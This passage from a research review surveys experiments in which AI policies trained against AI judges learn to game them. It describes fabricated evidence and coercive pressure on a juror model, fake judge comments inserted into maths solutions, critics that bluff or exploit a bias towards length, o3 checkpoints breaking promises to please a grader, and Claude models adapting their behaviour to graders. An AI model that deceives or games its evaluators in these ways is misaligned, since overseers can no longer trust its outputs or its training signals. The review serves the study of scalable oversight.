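Training raised the average change in the sceptical juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller policy and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. After training, the juror's final belief averaged about 0.96, close to certainty, even though some cases had much weaker evidence than others.

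The policies also invented more evidence after training, with fabricated claims rising from about one per game to more than six. An auditing model counted a claim as fabricated if it added a specific fact, such as a named witness or a document, that was not on the list. One trained policy cited surveillance video from a pub in a game based on an archive that ends in 1913. After training, fabrications appeared in 73% of games with a neutral juror (starting at 0.5) and in nearly all games with the sceptical juror.

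After training on the trials, both policies also invented substantially more facts in two tasks they had not been trained on, and the larger policy's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient.

The prompt gave the policy a fixed set of facts and asked it to be honest, but the reward depended only on the juror's belief. The trained prosecutors argued from different facts, so their gains in persuasion can't be attributed to presentation. Those gains were much larger than the shifts in the earlier tests without training, where persuasive cues usually moved judges' scores by a few percent.

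The juror also had little reason to doubt the prosecutor's inventions, such as a witness, because it had been told that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that any evidence revealed was always true. The experiment is therefore better evidence that policies will learn to lie to a judge that cannot check their claims than that rhetoric easily sways AI judges.

Some of what the policies learned was closer to presentation. They more often told the juror what probability of guilt to hold, which adds no evidence. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which strategies were associated with large changes in belief, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Pressing the juror in this way had one of the strongest associations, as did inventing and distorting evidence. Logical argument also had a positive association. But the analysis looked at each strategy separately, so if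 a prosecutor both invented a witness and pressed the juror, it linked the full change in belief to both strategies.

### Whether the policies recognised their inventions

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the policy recognizes that it is false, and hallucination if it does not. To distinguish the two, they collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the policy from each stage whether the claims were true according to the evidence on record.

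Inventions from late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests they had become more blatant. But given the same set of claims, later versions of the policy recognised fewer as false. Policies also did worse when asked in the middle of the trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked the question on its own.

The decline in recognition is hard to interpret because every claim in this test was false. A policy that had only become more likely to answer "true" would show the same decline.

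Wei and colleagues added a training objective for spotting fabrications. The policies learned to spot them with nearly perfect accuracy, but still used about as many misaligned strategies per game as policies trained without that objective.

### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues classified 42 persuasion strategies and counted 11 as misaligned because they either distort the facts or coerce the listener. They then compared several ways to discourage these 11.

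With guidance, the prompt defines all 42 strategies and forbids the misaligned ones. For clean demonstrations, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 614 games, written by either the policy itself or GPT-5.4 mini, in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. For each misaligned strategy the auditor finds in a game, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward.

| Method | Measured | Fall in misaligned strategies, 4B | Fall, 8B |
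|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before GRPO | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the policy's own demonstrations | Before GRPO | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4 mini's demonstrations | Before GRPO | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4 mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Guidance and demonstrations alone did not stop the policies from quickly returning to misaligned strategies once GRPO rewarded only the change in belief. Policies trained on GPT-5.4 mini's demonstrations remained somewhat less misaligned than the others. In some games, the policy correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument.

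The penalty lasted but made the policies less persuasive. With guidance and the penalty, the change in the juror's belief grew by 27% for the smaller policy and 26% for the larger one. Adding GPT-5.4 mini's demonstrations raised these gains to 31% and 49%. Based on the published averages, training on belief alone, without guidance, had increased the change in belief by about 76% and 132%.

The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, possibly because it depends on whether a strategy appears in a game and not on how often. The policy receives the same penalty for inventing six facts as for inventing one.

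The same Qwen3.5 model played the juror, supplied the penalty and, as auditor, counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from misconduct that the auditor no longer detects. Doctoral students checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, including some by policies trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of them. This is fairly reassuring, although the students saw the auditor's verdicts first, and the games by these policies came from step 100 instead of step 200. The comparison between methods also looked similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

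### Rewarding better moral arguments

Inventing evidence helps a model less when it argues about a moral dilemma, so changes in its style and reasoning are easier to see. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model, which they call 4B, on 156 dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky. A logic solver had confirmed that, in each dilemma as the researchers formalised it, no action could fulfil both conflicting duties.

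For each prompt, the policy wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

To separate the effects of logic and rhetoric, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the judge give separate verdicts on each pair for logic, rhetoric, dialectic (how well the argument helps to resolve the issue and answers objections) and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. Across 144 groups of the policy's own arguments, the overall ranking correlated most strongly with dialectic (0.94), followed by logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53).

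The order was different for arguments written by people. The overall verdict matched the rhetoric verdict most often, in 94% of the pairs with a clear overall winner, and the logic verdict least often, in 82%. Testing a judge on ordinary text therefore doesn't show what it will reward during training. The verdicts also don't show that the policy's logic improved, because they all came from one model in one response, and an assured tone might have made the logic verdict more favorable too.

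The judge favoured longer arguments within each group, so the reward included a separate deduction for arguments longer than the group's average. This nearly removed the advantage of length, but the arguments still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The deduction has no effect if all eight arguments in a group get longer together, since none of them is then longer than average.

The researchers also tracked 101 features of language and layout as the policy repeatedly answered the same dilemmas. "Must" and "should" became much more common, by about one standard deviation, or a quarter of that after adjusting for length. These words also had the strongest association with reward. Words such as "because" and "though" became rarer. Bullet points became more common even though they were associated with slightly lower reward, which is further evidence that a style can spread without the judge rewarding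 it.

This is still not a change of presentation alone. An argument with fewer reasons and concessions has lost some of its content.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested whether arguing this way went with better judgment:

| Behaviour on held-out tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when ambiguous options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
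| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment did not improve. The evaluated model itself scored indirect advice and framing. A larger Gemma model not used in training gave very different framing scores but confirmed the direction of both changes. Two further runs showed the same overall pattern, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning.

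Each version was trained only once, and no person rated the policy's arguments. Every run also used the policy as its own judge, so the new style may partly reflect a model's tendency to rate its own style of writing higher.

### An earlier experiment with human evaluators

The best-known evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing comes from older models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human approval, but did not set out to train persuasive models. They used two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder for programming.

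In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward came from a separate reward model trained either on human evaluations of such arguments or on general chat preferences. In the programming task, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only a few simple tests.

People then evaluated outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

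| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. Because both content and presentation changed, the experiments can't separate their effects on false acceptances.

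Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer 86 to 88% of the reading questions, so the policy usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model, which acted as the judge, had not seen the stories at all, so it couldn't have recognised a right answer.

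Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or prompt therefore explains part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

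Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies shorten inputs, and that a judge without the passage is a realistic stand-in for people who have no time to check long documents. Their argument reasonably describes some oversight problems, but it doesn't justify treating the size of the effect as typical of ordinary training.

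The later experiment by Wei and colleagues avoids one of these problems, because its policies had all the evidence and still invented more. But its juror, like the judge in the earlier experiment, had no access to the facts that would have exposed a false argument. This lack of access probably matters more than whether the training is meant to produce persuasion.

### Persuasion gains with few invented facts

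Training for persuasion does not always lead to so much fabrication. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama 3.2 model from 2024 against an AI listener. It links the gains in persuasiveness to more information and better calibration, which also change the content but may improve it.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with eight billion parameters on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social media users, all played by GPT-4o mini. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons, but mostly from a low level. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation fell in the other model's posts.

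El and Zou also showed people product descriptions that one of the models wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. An AI check found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the trained model's descriptions, up from 2.3% before training. Even if every description with a misrepresentation won its comparison, instead of the expected half, this would explain only about 1.3 of the 6.2 points above an even split. Unless the check missed many false claims, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps better wording or a better choice of true details.

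Success in persuading AI listeners may not carry over to people as it did there. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments of belief change and how people actually responded to arguments. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured persuasion directly in people. They trained a reward model on 56,283 political conversations to predict changes in people's opinions. At each turn, they used it to select the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This best-of-n selection did not change the model writing the replies.

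With two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, selecting for persuasion increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points and added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, because telling a model to use fabricated information produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion.

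When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from better-chosen claims or better presentation. Separating the two would require comparing replies that make the same claims in different ways.

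## Training experiments with a weaker judge, with and without debate

The jurors and judges in the persuasion experiments heard only one side. In a debate, one model gives an answer, another model attacks it, and a judge who may be weaker than both decides. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Several groups have tested whether an opponent stops a model from learning to fool its judge. Their evidence on presentation is indirect, because the models could also change the content of their answers.

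### Mathematics with a hidden answer key

Scalable oversight is meant for tasks without an answer key, but researchers often test it on tasks that have one, such as mathematics. They keep the key out of training and use it to count how many solutions are correct and how often the judge was misled. They can also train another policy directly on the key, which shows roughly how well training with an ideal judge would work.

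Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those of a selective American mathematics contest, half for training and half for validation. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. Its weights stayed frozen.

A single policy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both sides of the debate. It wrote a solution when acting as the solver, and read a solution and wrote a short objection when acting as the critic. It could reason privately in both roles, but the judge did not see that reasoning.

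The judge then gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If the judge accepted the solution in six of the eight verdicts, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, even if it was right.

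Kenton and colleagues would use only the solver's first answer after deployment. They accept that the critic may lie because its purpose is to make the training reward more accurate.

### Measuring how badly the judge is misled

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a judge when most solutions are correct, because a judge that accepts everything still looks good. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. Suppose a judge reads 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

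| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 63 true positives (TP) | 9 false positives (FP) |
| Judge rejects | 7 false negatives (FN) | 21 true negatives (TN) |

The coefficient combines all four counts:

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The score is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong. The judge in the table scores 0.61.

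Now suppose the policy learns to make its solutions more convincing, but the number of correct ones stays at 70. The judge accepts 68 of these and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 74%, but its MCC falls by more than half, to 0.29.

Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking. MCC can also fall because the policy gets more problems right, but this effect is small here. If the judge in the table kept the same error rates while the share of correct solutions rose from 70% to 75%, its MCC would fall only from 0.61 to 0.60.

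### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the judge's MCC took much longer to decline, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
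| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the gap between training on the judge and training on the key:

> gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is rough because both differences are small. It would be 23% at the lower end of the interval for debate, and 66% at the lower end of the interval for the answer key, which rests on a single run. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

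The levelling off matters more than the two extra points, because developers without a key can't tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, the solver also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. It learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts, but it did not develop the other habits to the same extent.

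The tone and the fake comments are presentation, while the shortcuts are part of the content. Separating their effects would require scoring the same solutions with the comments removed. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a capable policy readily learns tricks of presentation, because the comments became almost universal although they add nothing to the mathematics.

These tricks also carried over to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on the key, the reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. The gap was much smaller when they trained on the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy could therefore learn to fool the judge on a few vulnerable prompts and then do so everywhere, as the theory of general strategies suggests.

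It isn't clear why the critic helped. The obvious explanation is that a confident wrong step stops earning a bonus once the critic points out the mistake. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so slower learning may have delayed some of the hacking.

Simpler changes did not work. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of marking one. Asking for short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered the peak and made the decline steeper. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the required format left the policy less capacity for the mathematics.

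### Critics that fool the judge

The critic had to follow a word limit. In early runs without one, its objections kept growing until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

Penalizing the critic for exceeding a word limit prevented this, whether the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words. The limits also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, training by debate will probably produce critics that hack the judge.

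Even with the limits, many objections were crude. The critic used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. It also learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems. Some of its objections were sound, such as when it pointed out a step the solver had skipped. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did.

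Most of the critics were told to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. The reward overrode these instructions, and critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training still brought its accuracy back to a similar peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. This judge was hacked faster. The critic bluffed and fabricated quotations from the solution, and this often worked. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to that of the standard judge with a critic. The replies were no more professional than the objections, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference.

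Another experiment suggests that convincing a judge of the truth is hard. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a frozen model. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too reluctant to change its mind.

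### Why a similar experiment ended differently

Wells and colleagues (2026) also used mathematics, a weaker judge and a policy that played both solver and critic. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The solver's accuracy can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a critic's arguments lead the judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded. The solver keeps learning mathematics until the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

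The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | Hard for the starting policy | Mostly within its reach |
| Private reasoning | No deliberate restriction | Cut to 768 tokens to make the problems harder |
| Visible objections | At most 50 to 150 words | No comparably tight limit |
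| Judge during training | Held up for much longer | Misled by the critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. If a policy can already solve nearly every problem, its critic has few real errors to find, so it has more incentive to invent some. The word limit may matter as much, since their own critics became dominant without it. No experiment has varied these differences separately.

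Other attempts to train debaters have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report the improvement its title describes. It used reading questions and hid the text from the judge, so the debaters could help by supplying evidence. In Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails*, reinforcement learning on another form of debate led to degenerate strategies that exploited the judge model, even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

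It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this with best-of-n selection, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, and 50 objections to each solution. A weaker judge scored every combination.

On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an objection to each solution largely corrected the drop. Selecting the most damaging objections, which imitates training the critic, made no measurable difference.

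Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where policies trained against a frozen critic did no better than policies trained without one. The two results may be compatible, because selecting among existing answers applies only mild pressure and can't produce a trick that works on every question. A policy trained for many steps can learn which objections the critic will raise and how to persuade the judge despite them, unless the critic keeps learning too.

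### When an untrained critic helps

A judge could benefit from hearing objections even if nobody trains the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

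They measured the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. For each group, the F1 score is twice the number of solutions the judge labels correctly, divided by that number plus the judge's errors in both directions:

> F1 for correct solutions = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score for wrong solutions uses TN in place of TP. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. The judge in the earlier table scores 0.89 on correct solutions and 0.72 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.81.

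The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
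| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Its false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, which is useful for training because every wrong solution the judge accepts is rewarded. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points because the baseline improved.

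Elasky and colleagues attribute the pattern to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited and failed in the other two. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established.

The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater was a poor predictor of how much the critic helped the judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for its debater, but still made good use of the critic. The smaller gpt-oss model solved 59.0%, compared with 67.7% for its debater, and gained almost nothing from the critic.

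A reader of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the work, objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, so debate could look better just by making the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings, which answers the objection fairly well.

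A bigger problem is that debate's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. The online account adds results on mathematics, where the smaller gpt-oss model scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate therefore undid the harm from the proposer's advocacy but did no better than showing the model the solution alone. The larger Qwen pair did better with debate than with either alternative, scoring 0.690, compared with 0.641 for the solution alone and 0.535 for consultancy.

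The judges also seem to have relied heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop must come from problem difficulty, since the critic gets the harder problems wrong. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just endorsed the critic's opinion.

That is fairly safe with an untrained critic that is free to agree, but much less safe with a critic that gains from every rejection, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. This may also explain why replies to the critic added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues but helped the weakened judge in training. Their untrained critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, so the proposer had few false objections to answer. Trained critics do raise false objections, which the proposer can expose in a reply.

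### People and AI models as judges

People may use a debate differently from AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on 100 factual questions about little-known science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each. The judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The study included 507 human judgments across five experiments, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

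| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single model defending one statement did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

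Debate clearly changed some people's minds, but a larger sample would be needed to show that it leads people to the truth. Participants chose between two statements, so guessing alone would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. The published percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 people, which is not reliably better than chance.

The title is also slightly unfair to the AI judges. Most of them already knew the facts and had little room to improve, and all but Gemma finished well ahead of the people. Gemma's result is the worrying one, because its number of correct answers fell by about a third even though an equally capable debater argued for the truth in every debate.

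Discussion among AI judges did not reliably make their verdicts more accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict after the debate, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. These judges were told to hold true or false beliefs about the topic, which is why their accuracy started so low. In panels of seven judges with varied models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and in panels made up of a single model, they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

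### Arguing for what the model believes

Debate depends on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested a similar idea with 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models for their views several times and in different words, and kept only the questions on which each model was consistent. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

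All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, but another judge, GPT-5, rated their arguments for the opposite view as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whichever spoke second, so a critic with the last word may have an advantage unrelated to its argument.

This result looks encouraging for debate, but the experiment can't show whether the debaters' sincerity helped or, more simply, the judge already agreed with them. The judge picked the same side of a question in 78 to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' views, as models trained on similar text often would, then a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, also had a fairly obvious answer.

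The debaters had no training in persuasion. The critic models in Kenton and colleagues' experiments at first conceded when a solution was right, but by the end they attacked almost everything. If honesty has a natural advantage, it may not last once training rewards winning.

### Questions without clear answers

Before relying on a critic, developers can test it on problems with known answers to see whether it spots errors that the judge misses, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues recommend this kind of audit. It would have to continue during training, because the critic and the solutions it criticises will change.

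It is still unclear how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be before debate stops helping. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability is moderate, so that the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. This fits Gemma's poor result, but they did not vary the gap by itself, and their human judges differed from the models in many other ways. Kenton and colleagues tested judges that were only moderately weaker than the policy and came from the same model family.

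The mathematics results may not carry over to open-ended work. A competent judge can check a criticism of the third line of a proof by redoing that line, but has no such check for the criticism that a research plan is unimaginative or an essay is condescending, and so has little to go on except how well each side argues. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to recognise in such work. They also suggest that a stronger judge could replace the answer key, although it might make the same mistakes as the training judge.

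Debate may also do little to stop presentation from swaying the judge when the answer is correct. A critic helps by finding errors, so if two correct solutions differ only in tone and the judge prefers the more assured one, the critic has no error to point out. The solver can then keep getting a higher score for its tone. The way the critic presents its objections could also sway the judge. None of these experiments compared the same solutions and objections in different styles, so the size of either effect is unknown.

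## Reports from working systems

Outside research experiments, developers use AI judges to train large models and to improve products already in use, and some have published reports of what went wrong. These reports show whether the effects found in the laboratory occur in practice, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because developers usually change several things at once and seldom train a second version for comparison. The evidence is also indirect, because none of the developers kept the content of the answers fixed.

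### Whose preferences o3 followed

A model that aims to please its grader behaves like one that aims to do what the developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told these two aims apart by giving models false beliefs. They used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

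For the main honesty test, the researchers fine-tuned two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The documents for the other copy swap these preferences. None of the documents show a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then took a coding test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

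| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep the promise 91% of the time, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint was again far more sensitive than the early one.

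Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences about coding style, which are closer to presentation. For example, the documents might say that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones, a choice that makes no difference to a Python program. Averaged over three style choices and 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader's preference more than the early one did, whether that preference conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on simple programming tasks, but results on some of the others were mixed.

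This result fits the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues that varied training favours reward-seeking. However, it comes from a single training run, and vigji looked for the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it.

A model's tendency to side with its grader doesn't show that it is good at swaying one. The documents told the model what the grader liked, and the experiment did not measure whether a real judge gave the results higher scores. To sway a judge, a policy has to produce what that judge actually overvalues, and a policy that aims to please its grader can guess wrong. The Llama policy that did so well on Arena-Hard was able to sway its judge, regardless of what it believed about that judge.

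### How Claude writes when it expects a grader

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic looked for signs that its models reason about graders without writing about them. Researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into short verbal descriptions. They sampled 50 points in each of tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes, then used a Claude-based classifier to pick out the descriptions that concerned a grader.

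In about 5% of episodes, they found such descriptions even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The classifier judged that in 0.5% of all sampled episodes the model adapted its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, because the classifiers may be wrong and the tool read only a small part of each episode.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test of whether a model's awareness of a grader affects its answers. The researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to being graded, and weakened them while the model worked on coding tasks from its training. They chose tasks where they saw a high risk that the model would exploit the grader.

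In the text meant for the user, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the instructions. The part of the reward that depends on behaviour also fell, and fell most when the researchers targeted the most specific pattern.

This comes close to showing that a commercial model can score higher without changing the content of its answers, because all three habits concern presentation. Anthropic found that weakening the habits mainly changed the style of the solutions rather than their overall content or approach, but it did not quantify this. Some of the lost reward could therefore be due to slightly worse solutions.

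Another of Anthropic's tests makes the cause less clear. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the habits and the reward also declined, but the model's awareness of the grader dropped only modestly. Other features of the training tasks must therefore encourage the habits too. The researchers ran these analyses on a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways.

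### A judge for answers in Indian languages

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at Gnani.AI report several problems of this kind from training a model for English and eight Indian languages. To extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks that no program can check, they trained one branch of the model against an AI judge, but did not release that branch.

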